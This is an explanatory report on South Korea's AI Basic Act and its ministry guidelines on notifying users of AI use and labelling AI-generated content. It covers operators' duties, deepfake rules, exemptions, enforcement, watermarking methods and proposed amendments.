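# South Korea's guidelines on AI transparency and the labelling of AI-generated content

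## What are the guidelines, and whom do they bind?

The Guidelines on Ensuring AI Transparency (인공지능 투명성 확보 가이드라인) are a compliance manual from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). They cover how companies should tell people that a product or service uses artificial intelligence, and how they should label the text, images, sound and video that AI produces. The duty to do so comes from the AI Basic Act, whose formal title describes it as a framework law for developing AI and establishing a foundation of trust. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

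Only Article 31 of the Act sets out transparency duties. In the list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the longest chapter is about developing the industry, with article titles on subjects such as training data, start-ups and data centres.

### Three layers of rules

The Act is the top layer. Below it sits the Enforcement Decree, in which the government fills in what the Act leaves open, and which is just as binding. Article 23 of the Decree covers transparency, including the forms that a notice or label may take. (The Act has an Article 23 of its own, on clusters of AI companies, so a bare reference to "Article 23" can mislead.)

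The guidelines have no legal force. *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a sister document from MSIT (과학기술정보통신부) on the duties that come with high-impact AI, states that the guideline is not binding and is meant to help companies carry out what the law requires. The ministry issued five such guidelines under the Act. The other three cover AI safety, how to decide whether a system counts as high-impact, and impact assessments.

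A company that departs from the transparency guidelines but satisfies Article 31 and the Decree in some other way has therefore broken no rule. It would still be taking a risk, because the ministry that wrote the guidelines also investigates breaches and issues orders, so the guidelines are the best available indication of how it will read the law. They also contain much of the practical detail. For example, Asia Business Daily's report on their release highlighted the distinction between output that stays inside a service, where labelling can be flexible, and output that people share outside it.

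### The duties in Article 31

Article 31 covers generative AI and high-impact AI. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim paraphrases the Act's definition of generative AI as AI that mimics the structure and characteristics of its input data to produce text, sound, images, video and other creative content. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines high-impact AI as systems that both could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and operate in a field on a statutory list. The list includes energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport, health care, medical devices and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. It also includes hiring and loan decisions, government decisions about public services, and the assessment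 of schoolchildren. The government can add further fields by decree.

The duties are these:

1. Prior notice, Article 31(1): a company that offers a product or service using high-impact or generative AI must tell users beforehand that it runs on such AI.
2. Output label, Article 31(2): a company that offers generative AI, or a product or service using it, must mark the output as the work of generative AI.
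3. Deepfake output, Article 31(3): a company that uses AI to provide sound, images or video that people can hardly tell from reality must disclose this in a way that users can clearly recognise.

The duty to give prior notice covers more kinds of AI than the duty to label output. A bank's loan-scoring system that only calculates a number is high-impact but not generative, so it requires prior notice but no output label. A chatbot that writes poems requires both.

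### Operators and users

The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Act's transparency duties bind only "AI business operators" ("operators"). The statutory definition covers companies, associations, individuals and state bodies, so a public agency that offers citizens a chatbot can be an operator.

Operators come in two types, and Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) gives examples of each. A developer makes AI and provides it to others, as Naver does with its HyperCLOVA model and OpenAI with ChatGPT. A service operator builds its own product or service on a developer's AI, as the Korean company Wrtn Technologies does with its writing service. English translations call this second type an "AI-using business operator" or an "AI deployer". In 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's column, the typical service operator is an online shop that simply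 connects an outside company's language model to its customer-service chatbot. A firm does not become an operator merely because its staff summarise internal documents with generative AI.

A company can be both a developer and a service operator. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives the example of a firm that develops its own generative AI and also offers loan screening. Such a firm is responsible for both generative and high-impact AI.

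Users, meaning everyone who receives an AI product or service, have no transparency duties under the Act, even if they are businesses with audiences of millions. Shin & Kim give the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The Act requires OpenAI to label the videos but places no duty on the YouTuber who publishes them.

The same firm's example of AI "de-aging", which makes actors look younger, involves a longer chain of parties. The company that develops the technology is a developer, and a second company that turns it into a service for film-makers is a service operator. The film company is a user and has no duties, and neither do the streaming platform that shows the film or its subscribers. The people most likely to mistake AI output for reality are therefore often several steps removed from the companies that must label it. They depend on the label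 still being there when the content reaches them, but Shin & Kim point out that the Act gives no basis for penalising a non-operator who removes it.

The boundaries between these roles are less clear than the examples suggest. A company that buys a hiring tool and runs it on job applicants looks like a user, going by the film example. Yet in the question-and-answer part of its high-impact guideline, the Ministry of Science and ICT (과학기술정보통신부) tells a firm that has only bought and operates a developer's system that service operators also need a risk-management plan. This seems to treat the buyer as an operator. The difference matters to applicants because Article 31(1) requires notice only to users, and the Act has a separate term for people whose life, safety or basic rights an AI product seriously affects. If the employer is the user, the tool's vendor meets its duty by notifying the employer.

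It is similarly unclear how the duties apply to developers and service operators. Shin & Kim write that they apply to operators that ultimately deliver AI to end users, which seems to exclude a developer that sells only to other companies. In their de-aging example, however, both the developer and the service operator must comply. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm BKL, was still complaining in November 2026 that the Act does not make clear who bears which duties. One of the pending bills described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) would divide the labelling duty between developers and service operators.

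Under Article 4, the Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so OpenAI must provide the same notices and labels as Naver. An operator without an address or office in the country must also appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of three thresholds, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists as 1 trillion won in annual revenue (about $662 million), 10 billion won in annual revenue from AI services, or a daily average of one million Korean users. According to Shin & Kim, the representative's tasks concern safety reports and high-impact AI, which leaves notices and labels to the foreign company itself.

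### Drafts and versions

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) announced the transparency guidelines on 15 January 2025, when it launched a team to write the Act's subordinate rules (Digital Policy Alert, *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*). It presented a draft Enforcement Decree to the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September. On 17 September it released draft notices and guidelines and opened a survey of opinion on the whole set. The formal comment period on the Decree ran from 12 November to 22 December. MSIT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives these dates and includes a promise to take comments on the guidelines until 21 January 2026. According to BKL, more than 70 consultations with industry and civic groups went into the subordinate rules.

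The final guidelines came out on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect and one day after that last deadline, so companies had no time to prepare using the final text. MSIT replaced them with a revised version on 27 January. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation worldwide, lists this revision without describing what changed, and lists no later one.

The AI Basic Act, which sits above the guidelines, has since been amended, though apparently without changing the duties of notice and labelling. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) sets out the amendments, which took full effect on 21 July 2026, together with changes to the Decree. The amendments mainly strengthen support for the industry and for the public sector's use of AI, and widen the list of groups that the state should help to gain access to AI. The column by the lawyer 이 appeared four weeks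 later and describes the duties of notice and labelling in the same terms as before.

In September 2026 the government began revising its guideline on how to identify high-impact AI, aiming to finish in January 2027 and publish by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). High-impact AI triggers the prior notice requirement, so a new reading of the term would change who must give notice even if the transparency guidelines stayed the same.

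### Fines, corrective orders and the grace period

Almost every account of the Act mentions its maximum fine of 30 million won, about $21,000. The fine applies to failing to give prior notice, not to failing to label content.

According to Shin & Kim, an operator that gives no prior notice faces an administrative fine directly under Article 43, while one that leaves off an output label faces a corrective order from the minister under Article 40(3) and is fined only if it disobeys. An overview by the law firm Cooley (2026) likewise does not list a missing label among its grounds for a fine, which are failing to notify users that AI is in use, failing to appoint a domestic representative, defying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. Some shorter summaries are less clear. Venture Square's guide for start-ups, *The Basic AI Act*, mentions the fine only as a penalty for disobeying the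 minister, so a reader could conclude that a missing prior notice also leads to a warning first.

Somewhat oddly, a shop that forgets to mention its chatbot's AI in the terms of service can be fined at once, while a company whose tool produces unlabelled deepfake videos is first ordered to comply, on Shin & Kim's reading that the deepfake rules also fall under labelling. In practice the order may be the more serious threat, since Article 40 also lets the minister suspend a service. Cooley describes suspension as a measure for services that endanger safety, and it would hurt a large operator far more than the fine. For a foreign company whose total revenue is just high enough to require a domestic representative, 30 million won is 0.003 per cent of a year's sales.

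For now MSIT is not using either route. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* recounts that the draft Decree of September 2025 already contained the idea of a grace period. In November the ministry promised at least a year without administrative fines. By the time the Act was in force, it had extended the promise to cover fact-finding investigations, and with them corrective orders. That extension matters most for labels, because a fine over a label can only follow a corrective order.

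During the grace period, the ministry can still investigate in what Shin & Kim call very exceptional circumstances, meaning serious social problems, including loss of life or violations of human rights. The ministry decides how much harm an unlabelled deepfake would have to cause to qualify.

The duties have applied since 22 January 2026 despite the grace period, so an operator that gives no notice is in breach of the Act even if no one enforces the duty. The grace period lasts at least one year, so it will end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. As of early December 2026, MSIT had apparently not announced whether it would extend it. MSIT runs a help desk through the Korea Software Industry Association, where companies can ask which duties apply to them.

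## How must operators notify users and label what AI produces?

### Prior notice

Prior notice is the duty that carries an immediate fine, and it is the easiest to meet. According to Shin & Kim's newsletter on the content industry, which cites the guidelines, an operator can put the notice in the terms of service, the sign-up process or a contract, or show it on the screen of an app or program. An offline business can put up a sign where customers will clearly see it before they use the service. In another summary, Shin & Kim add the product itself and its user manual, which would suit a household appliance. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to prepare their notices in Korean.

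The operator may choose among these places, so a sentence in the terms of service apparently meets the duty, even though few users will read it. At a seminar covered by 문 (2026) in *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?*, Jeong Ho-seon of the law firm Hwawoo told game companies that they could meet it with one general statement, on the loading screen or in the terms, that AI was used for some of the backgrounds and characters. Jeong thought this statement, together with internal logs of AI use, would give them a sufficient legal defence.

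### Labels inside a service

The rules for labelling output depend mostly on whether it stays inside the service that generated it. While it does, the operator can put the label either on the output or in the surrounding interface. Once a user downloads or shares the output, the label must be on the output itself, because a label in the interface is not saved or shared with it. This applies even if the interface already showed a label.

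The ministry added this distinction after the September 2025 draft. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* lists it among the main changes and notes that the transparency guidelines changed more than the other four. According to BKL, the draft also called for labels that both people and software could read. The final rules relaxed this, letting the operator choose one or the other for most output.

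For output that stays inside a service, Shin & Kim summarise the rules by type of service:

- **Chatbots and other conversational services** can open with a notice or keep a logo in the chat window. A line on the screen stating that an AI model generates the data in real time will also do. Where there is no room for text, the operator can use a tooltip, a short explanation that appears when the user hovers over or presses something. Shin & Kim think that a virtual pop star who chats with fans would fall under these rules too.
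- **Voice assistants** need a spoken or on-screen notice before use. A physical product, such as a voice-controlled appliance, can carry the statement on its casing. If the user starts each exchange by calling the assistant, the operator need not repeat the notice every time.
- **Games and metaverse services** must reveal that a character is AI, either in the character's name or when it first speaks to the player. If the voices are AI-made, the company tells players when they log in or otherwise start to play.
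- **Productivity tools**, such as software that helps to draft documents, need a logo in the interface and a notice before use, but no label on each output.

A chatbot's opening message can apparently serve as both prior notice and output label, since both may appear on the screen before the conversation starts. A letter drafted in a productivity tool needs no label while it is on the drafting screen, but needs one as soon as the user downloads it. This exemption is narrower than it looks, because people usually draft documents to send them somewhere.

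### Labels on exported output

Article 23 of the Decree lets operators label ordinary output with either a visible label or a machine-readable mark, but if they use the mark they must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. Under the guidelines, the operator of a service with a download function gives that notice at the time of download. The table follows Shin & Kim's summary of what the guidelines accept for each medium.

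| Exported output | Visible label | Machine-readable mark, plus a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Text files | Statement in the document header | File metadata |
| Code | Statement in the project description or in comments within the code | None listed |
| Images | Logo in the image | Digital watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo on part of the screen, or a notice at the start | Digital watermark or metadata |
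| Audio | Short spoken statement at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |
| Other files | Statement in a suitable place, such as the header or the first slide | Metadata, such as the author field |

Only the person who downloads the file sees the accompanying notice, and that person has just used an AI tool and probably knows it. If they send the picture to a friend, the friend sees no label and would need detection software to find the mark. An operator can therefore comply fully and still leave almost everyone who sees the picture uninformed. Deepfakes are an exception because they fall under stricter rules.

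It is also unclear whether "at least once" means one notice per user or one per file, for example when someone downloads a hundred pictures. Shin & Kim's wording ties the notice to the time of download, which suggests one per file but does not settle the question.

### How machine-readable marks work

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph or the software that edited it. In the simplest case, an operator writes "AI-generated" in the author field, but anyone with ordinary software can erase that label. Secure metadata adds a digital signature. The tool that makes the file records how it did so and signs the record, and anyone can later check the signature, according to *콘텐츠 진위성에 관한 개요*, an overview by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a lobby group for software companies. The signature reveals tampering but does not prevent someone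 from deleting the whole record.

Metadata normally survives when people copy a file or send it unchanged. But a screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata, and converting or uploading a file can also remove it. 김 (2026) reports in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요"* that Korean companies selling into the European Union have been advised to test whether their marks survive file conversion, re-editing and uploading to platforms.

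An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. Software slightly alters the pixels of an image, or the data stream of a sound or video file, to encode a small amount of information that a matching detector can read. As the BSA points out, this information remains even if someone deletes the metadata. Heavy editing can still damage it.

A language model often has several suitable choices for the next word in a sentence, and a text watermark tilts those choices in a pattern that a detector can recognise statistically. OpenAI announced such a system in October 2026, and *오픈AI, 앤트로픽 이어 AI 생성 텍스트에 워터마크…EU 먼저* (박, 2026) gives the company's own figures for its detection rate. In a passage of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), the detector finds the watermark 92 per cent of the time. Replacing 10 per cent of the words with synonyms lowers the rate to 66 per cent, and replacing 25 per cent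 lowers it to 17 per cent. The watermark is also harder to detect in short passages and mathematical formulas, because they leave the model fewer words to choose from.

OpenAI is introducing the watermark in the EU first and leaves it off by default for developers who build on its models. Anthropic began marking output in the EU in August. 이 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽, AI 생성물에 '투명' 워터마크 심는다* that Anthropic designed its mark to survive copying and some editing.

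The best-known way to combine metadata and watermarks is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to the BSA, the software that creates a file records its origin and editing history as a "content credential" and signs it with a private key. The software then embeds the credential in the file, and can keep a second copy in a database that an invisible watermark points to. Someone who doubts the file can check the credential with the matching public key.

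The guidelines apparently do not require C2PA or any other named standard. Shin & Kim's summary mentions only watermarking and metadata in general, so an operator seems free to use its own system, even if other companies' detectors cannot read it. By contrast, EU law requires marks that software can detect reliably and that are compatible with other systems, according to 김.

### Deepfake outputs

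The test in Article 31(3) is whether the output looks or sounds hard to tell from reality. On its wording, the output need not show a real person, deceive anyone or do harm, so a photorealistic image of a street that does not exist could count, while a crude caricature of the president would not. Many cases lie in between, and it is unclear whether they should be judged from the viewpoint of an attentive viewer or of someone scrolling quickly on a phone. Kang Ji-won, the BKL lawyer, told Kim that companies need more detailed examples of what does and does not count as a deepfake.

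Deepfake outputs must carry a visible label, or an audible one for sound. An operator may add a machine-readable mark, but it cannot replace this label. The Act requires a label that users can clearly recognise, and an invisible watermark does not warn someone watching a video. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* quotes the ministry describing watermarks on AI content as a minimum safety measure against the misuse of deepfakes.

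The Decree is less clear on this point than the guidelines. As Shin & Kim paraphrase it, Article 23(3) calls for a notice or label that users can readily perceive by sight, by hearing or via software. On its own, the last option seems to allow a mark that only a program can detect. An operator might rely on that reading, arguing that the Decree is binding and the guidelines are not. But it would have to explain how users can clearly recognise a mark they need a program to see, and the ministry has already taken the opposite view.

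Video has the strictest rule. An ordinary AI video can carry a notice at the start, but a deepfake video needs a logo or similar label for as long as the AI-made material is on screen. Shin & Kim's English text describes the logo as running throughout playback, but the firm's Korean text limits it to the AI-generated part. Digital Today, a technology news site, also refers to the AI-edited segment. On the narrower reading, a one-hour documentary with two minutes of deepfake footage needs the logo for only those two minutes. The rule makes sense because people share videos in short clips, and a clip from the middle would not include an opening notice.

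That reasoning applies equally to sound, but Shin & Kim record no matching rule for it. They say a short statement at the beginning is enough for audio in general. A cloned voice therefore seems to need only an opening announcement, which anyone who hears only a later excerpt will miss.

Operators must also consider the age, physical abilities and social circumstances of their main users. In the draft Decree, as summarised by the technology trade association CCIA (2025), this duty seemed to cover notices and labels in general, but Shin & Kim list it only under deepfake outputs and give no examples. A blind user cannot see a logo in the corner of the screen, and a child who cannot yet read gets no help from a written caption, so a service aimed at either group would presumably need a spoken label. Because the duty refers to main users, a general-purpose app probably need not prepare a version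 for every group.

Korean law does not require deepfakes to carry a machine-readable mark as a backup, so if someone crops out the logo, software may have nothing left to detect. EU law requires both kinds of label on a deepfake, and Jung Won-jun, a researcher at the law firm Lee & Ko, told 김 that the EU designed them so that neither could replace the other.

### An image generator, step by step

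Suppose a company runs an app that turns written descriptions into pictures. A user signs up, then makes and downloads two pictures, first a cartoon of a cat and then a realistic picture of a politician giving a speech that never took place.

1. **Signing up.** The company owes prior notice that the app runs on generative AI. A line in the terms of service or on the opening screen is enough.
2. **The cartoon appears in the app.** The company owes an output label, which can be a notice or logo in the interface. The picture itself can stay clean.
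3. **The user downloads the cartoon.** The file must now carry the label. The company can put a visible logo in the picture, or it can use a watermark or metadata and show a message at download that AI made the picture.
4. **The politician appears in the app.** This picture is hard to tell from a photograph, so users must be able to recognise clearly that it is AI-made. Shin & Kim apply the more flexible in-service rule to deepfake outputs as well, so a label in the interface may still be enough. It would have to be prominent, and a logo on the picture would be safer.
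5. **The user downloads the politician.** The picture needs a visible label of its own. The watermark and message that were enough for the cartoon are not enough here.

The Act places no duty on a user who then posts the picture. It relaxes the rules on the label's form for artistic works, which could matter if the picture were satire.

The company will have difficulty telling the two kinds of download apart. A cartoon cat and a fake press photograph are easy to classify, but the same app will also produce painterly portraits and polished 3D scenes. The company would need software to rate how realistic each picture looks, and a rating that was too low could leave a deepfake without its required label. Putting a visible logo on every download avoids this problem, but it also marks many harmless pictures that the rules would have let the company leave without one.

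### Copied text and screenshots

The rules for exported text cover files and code, but they do not clearly cover the most common case, in which someone copies a chatbot's answer and pastes it into an email. According to Shin & Kim's Korean text, the export rules apply when a service offers a function for taking output elsewhere, such as downloading or sharing. A "copy" button might count as such a function, but selecting the same text with a mouse probably does not.

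Even if the rules do apply, it is hard to see where a label on text would go. The file's metadata is lost when someone pastes plain text elsewhere, and the user can easily delete an added sentence. A statistical watermark would stay in the words, but rewriting quickly weakens it, according to OpenAI's figures. The BSA considers mandatory labels on AI text impractical and would rather have companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The BSA is hardly neutral, because its members would bear the cost of labelling, but OpenAI's figures support its position on text that people go on to edit.

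Screenshots raise a similar problem. When users capture the screen with their phone's own controls, the operator seems to owe nothing more, because it has not provided an export function. Many games, however, have built-in tools for saving and sharing screenshots and clips, which may include AI-made scenery or characters. 문 reports that Jeong Ho-seon argued at the Hwawoo seminar that these files need no label. Jeong gave two reasons: a game scene blends so many elements that perfect real-time marking is close to impossible, and the capture tool merely records the experience of playing. The technical argument has some merit, but this is one lawyer's opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with the rule that output needs its own label once a sharing function takes it out of the service.

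## Who and what is exempt?

Article 31's transparency duties apply to operators, not to users, whatever users publish. The Decree exempts operators when the use of AI is obvious or when they use the AI only for internal work. An operator that provides an artistic deepfake must still label it, but may place the label more discreetly.

### Film-makers and other users

The guidelines do not cover people who use AI as a tool for work or creation. Their example, which Shin & Kim cite, is a film producer who puts AI-generated computer graphics into a movie. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at Hwawoo, explains in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (정, 2026) that the producer is not covered because the audience receives a film, not an AI.

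In Shin & Kim's de-aging example, the company that sells de-aging as a service is the last in the chain with any duties. It must label the altered footage it delivers and tell the film company that the service runs on generative AI, which it can do in the contract. The film company learns little from this, since it ordered the effect. Nobody in the chain has to label the film for viewers, who may take the younger face for archive footage or good make-up.

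A studio that builds its own de-aging software is harder to classify. Shin & Kim describe a user as a party that neither develops an AI system nor provides AI products or services, and this studio does develop one. The studio could argue that a developer under the Act must also provide the AI to others, while it provides only films. Hiring a contractor to build the software may not change its status. According to Lee, under the ministry's guideline on identifying high-impact AI, a company can count as the developer if it specified the functions and effectively controlled the design, even though another firm did the work.

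A company's status can also differ between services. In Lee's example, the same firm is a user of its internal translation tool, a service operator for its customer chatbot and a developer of a screening model it trained itself.

### The Decree's exemptions

Article 23 of the Decree contains two exemptions. In Shin & Kim's paraphrase, "all or part of the advance notice or labeling obligations" do not apply if the use of high-impact or generative AI is apparent, or if the AI is used "solely" for the operator's internal business.

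According to Shin & Kim, AI use can be apparent from the name of the product or service, or from text on the user's screen, the product's exterior or the output itself. An app called "AI Sketch Artist" would presumably need no separate prior notice, while a customer-service bot with a human name and portrait would. The exemption is of limited benefit, because wording that makes AI use apparent serves much the same purpose as a notice.

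The exemption can also lift the duty to label output, but the app's name makes the use of AI apparent only while the output is inside the app. Someone who is sent a downloaded drawing never sees that name, and the guidelines require a label on exported output even if the interface already had one. Words on the drawing would make the use of AI apparent, but they would also be a label. For a deepfake, the operator would have to argue that the use of AI is apparent in something people can hardly tell from reality. A prominent notice might support that argument inside the app, but hardly for an exported file. According to Asia Business Daily, a label that people can recognise is mandatory for deepfakes "without exception".

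Lee places the exemption for internal work in Article 23(4)(2) and writes that the transparency duties may not apply in such cases, without separating notices from labels. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, which covers the draft Decree, lists prior notice, output labels and the stricter deepfake rule, and applies both exemptions to "these obligations". Internal use therefore seems to be exempt from all three duties, although the words "all or part" in Shin & Kim's paraphrase allow a narrower reading.

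A software company that builds a chatbot for its staff does not have to label the chatbot's answers. It is less clear whether a company must label pictures that staff make with an internal image generator if it then publishes them, because the public sees the output of a tool that only staff use.

According to the Ministry of Science and ICT, the draft Decree would also have let the ministry add exemptions by public notice as technology changes. Shin & Kim's summary of the final Decree does not mention this power. The draft also gave operators credit for equivalent measures under other laws, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, but this provision was in the article on high-impact AI, so it probably does not cover notices and labels. The Act does not apply to AI used solely for national defence or national security.

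### Loan applicants and in-house AI

The exemption for internal work is most troubling where a company uses AI to judge outsiders. 김 reports an example from Kang Ji-won, the BKL lawyer, of a financial company that screens loan applications with AI it built itself. Because the company provides its customers with loans and uses the AI only internally, it could argue that it does not "provide" AI and so is not an operator. If that argument failed, it could presumably try the exemption for internal work.

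Under either argument, applicants would never learn that AI had assessed them. Kang pointed out that they need to know this to contest the result or seek redress, and asked for clearer definitions to rule out the company's reading.

Even the present text supports a good case against that reading. The Act names loan decisions and hiring among its high-impact fields, and companies mostly make such decisions internally. If making them internally exempted companies from giving prior notice, the duty would cover little in those fields.

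### Artistic and creative works

Article 31(3) lets an operator label an artistic or creative deepfake in a way that does not interfere with its exhibition or enjoyment. An ordinary deepfake video needs a visible mark for as long as the AI-made material is on screen. According to Shin & Kim, the notice for an artistic one can appear at a different time from the main content or be conveyed by non-visible means. A statement before the first scene or in the closing credits seems to fit.

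The "non-visible" option is more awkward. It covers spoken announcements, which are unobjectionable, but if it also covers metadata, viewers might get no notice they can perceive. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to make the use of AI clearly recognisable.

The relaxation covers only the label on deepfakes, so operators must still give prior notice. It doesn't affect film companies that buy in their effects, because they count as users and have no duty to label. It matters to operators that provide artistic works themselves or whose tools produce them. A company that runs a video generator will rarely know whether a customer wants a realistic clip of a president singing for a gallery, a satirical show or a fraud. It could ask, but a fraudster would lie and claim an artistic purpose.

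### Games and screenshots

Whether a game studio is exempt depends on how it uses AI. At Hwawoo's seminar on 18 August 2026, which 문 covered, Jeong Ho-seon said that a studio using a commercial AI tool only internally, to draw concept art or write quest text, may be only a user of that tool. If the studio builds generative AI into the game, so that characters converse with players or text appears in real time, it becomes a service operator. Shin & Kim make the same distinction.

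A forest that an artist generated with AI during a game's development needs no label, but an identical forest that the software generates during play does, even though players may not notice any difference.

It is less clear whether recorded voices are exempt. A studio that generates dialogue during development and ships it as ordinary sound files has used AI as a tool, just as it would for concept art. But the guidelines call for a notice at login if a game provides AI-based voices, and Shin & Kim's summary does not distinguish recorded lines from live speech. A studio could easily avoid the question by adding a sentence to the login screen.

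Jeong's argument that saved screenshots need no label also rests on proportion. Jeong said that requiring a label on the whole file goes further than the law's purpose justifies. This is a lawyer's opinion, not a ministry ruling, and neither of the Decree's exemptions clearly supports it. A shared screenshot is not internal, and the use of AI may not be apparent to someone who has never played the game.

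The argument about proportion is strongest when one AI character appears in a scene that human artists drew, because labelling the whole picture could itself mislead. Some screenshots may comply anyway, since the guidelines let studios identify an AI character in its displayed name, and a screenshot that includes the name is arguably labelled already.

### The bill to exempt simple editing

On 8 July 2026, Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers filed a bill that would add an exemption for editing. According to ZDNet Korea's *"생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화"...김우영 의원, AI기본법 개정안 발의* (2026), operators would not have to label content where AI only assists with standard editing, or where it does not materially change the user's data or its meaning. The article gives colour correction, tidying up the picture and generating a background as examples of simple editing. Kim argues that the law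 should stop people from hiding their use of AI without discouraging ordinary creative work that uses it as a tool.

The case for exempting colour correction is persuasive. If a photo editor uses generative AI to brighten a holiday picture, the label "AI-generated" misleadingly suggests that the photograph isn't real. People who see such labels everywhere may also stop paying attention to them.

A generated background can change a picture's meaning without altering the face, for example by moving a politician from an office to a riot. But the bill would require an operator to meet only one of its two conditions for exemption. If a new background counts as standard editing, the picture could go unlabelled even though its meaning has changed. In January the ministry defended watermarks as a minimum safety measure against deepfakes. An exemption this wide would weaken that measure unless it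 excluded deepfakes, and it is unclear whether it does. Requiring both conditions would remove most of the problem, though operators would still need software that can judge when an edit changes a picture's meaning.

The bill would also change the rule for artistic works by replacing "artistic or creative" expression with "cultural products", a term from the Framework Act on the Promotion of Cultural Industries. Operators could label these products in the least intrusive way necessary. The change would give operators a category that already exists in law, but because that law is about industry, the term may suit a commercial drama series better than an amateur's satire.

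Kim's bill was one of nine that lawmakers filed between 22 June and 3 August to amend the Act. 안 reported that by 7 August, seven had gone to the National Assembly's science and communications committee and two were in their public notice period.

### The Federation's request on in-house AI

The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, announced on 29 October 2026 that it had sent the ministry 19 requests for changes. The first concerns companies that build AI for their own employees and affiliates. According to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026), the Federation complains that the Act does not make clear whether these companies have an operator's duties. It wants the rules to treat in-house AI separately from services for outside customers, unless the AI is high-impact.

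The Decree's exemption for internal work already gives companies much of what the Federation wants on notices and labels. For example, it covers a firm that builds a writing assistant solely for its own staff. The Federation's request is broader because it concerns operator status, which brings other duties too, such as checking in advance whether a system is high-impact. A clear answer on status would settle whether all of these duties apply.

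The request would make more difference to notices and labels within business groups. A holding company and its affiliates may build an AI system together, but each is a separate legal entity. A company that supplies the system to another in the group looks like a developer providing AI to an outside company, and the exemption covers only the operator's own internal work. The Federation wants shared use within a group to count as internal if the affiliates meet security and management requirements.

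Kang's concern about loan applicants does not directly answer this, because the Federation's request excludes high-impact AI. But what counts as "high-impact" is unsettled, and Kang asked how the term applies to personnel decisions other than hiring. If a group's shared AI system drafts performance reviews, the managers who use it know that AI is involved, but the employees who read the reviews may be able to tell only from a label. The Federation's proposal would let affiliates share the system without that label if it is not high-impact. A separate bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party, which 안 describes, would classify AI as high-impact if it significantly affects decisions about job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management. The Federation's request would then not cover a system whose reviews weigh heavily in such decisions.

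## What do companies, civil society and lawmakers want changed?

By late September 2026, eight months after the Act took effect, MSIT's help desk had received 461 online queries. According to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), 212 of them (46 per cent) concerned the transparency duties. Another 117 were about how to tell whether a system is high-impact. These numbers are only a rough measure of confusion, because Article 31 applies to almost every company that offers generative AI and would probably top the list even if the rules were clear.

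### The industry's case

Jeong Ju-yeon, an administrative law specialist at the support organisation Startup Alliance, writes in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (2026) that companies broadly accept the aim of countering deepfakes and disinformation. Start-ups have generally not asked the government to scrap labelling, but companies are unsure what counts as AI output, who is responsible for labelling it, and whether a label can survive once the content circulates. Jeong, who is giving a personal view, worries most about AI that edits, assists or converts, because applying one rule to all of these uses may raise companies' costs while giving users little protection.

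Kang Ji-won, the BKL lawyer, said that clearer exemptions are the most urgent change. Kang wants the government to list uses that need no label, such as translation, spelling and grammar corrections, and minor style changes. Kim Woo-young's bill on simple editing has a similar aim. MSIT could add examples to the guidelines without waiting for parliament, but the guidelines are not binding and can't create an exemption that the Act and the Decree don't support.

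Companies also complain that invisible marks are hardly worth using, because the operator must still tell the user that AI made the output. This seems overstated for pictures, since people choose an invisible mark to keep the image clean, and a notice at download does not spoil it. The complaint is stronger for a small company that must buy or build watermarking software and add the notice as well. But if MSIT dropped the notice requirement, nobody without a detector would learn that AI had made the picture.

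An unnamed legal source told 조 that developers should bear the labelling duty because they have the technical means to embed invisible marks. This is right about text watermarks, because a shop whose chatbot uses someone else's model cannot add them without the developer's help. The argument is less convincing for metadata, which the shop's software can write into a file regardless of who made the model. The shop also controls the screen, so it is better placed to inform the user.

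Before the Act took effect, trade associations raised the question of which companies should have which duties. CCIA (2025) asked MSIT to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into their services. It also wanted "user" to mean the person who finally receives the product, not a company that integrates AI into its own service. BSA (2025) wrote in December that concerns it raised two months earlier were still unresolved.

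The most radical proposal comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from September 2025, recommends removing the mandatory disclosure rules from Article 31. ITIF argues that labels are technically fragile, differ between countries and create a false sense of security. It would replace the rules with voluntary standards such as C2PA, digital and AI literacy education, and rules against particular harms, including online harassment and deception in election campaigns.

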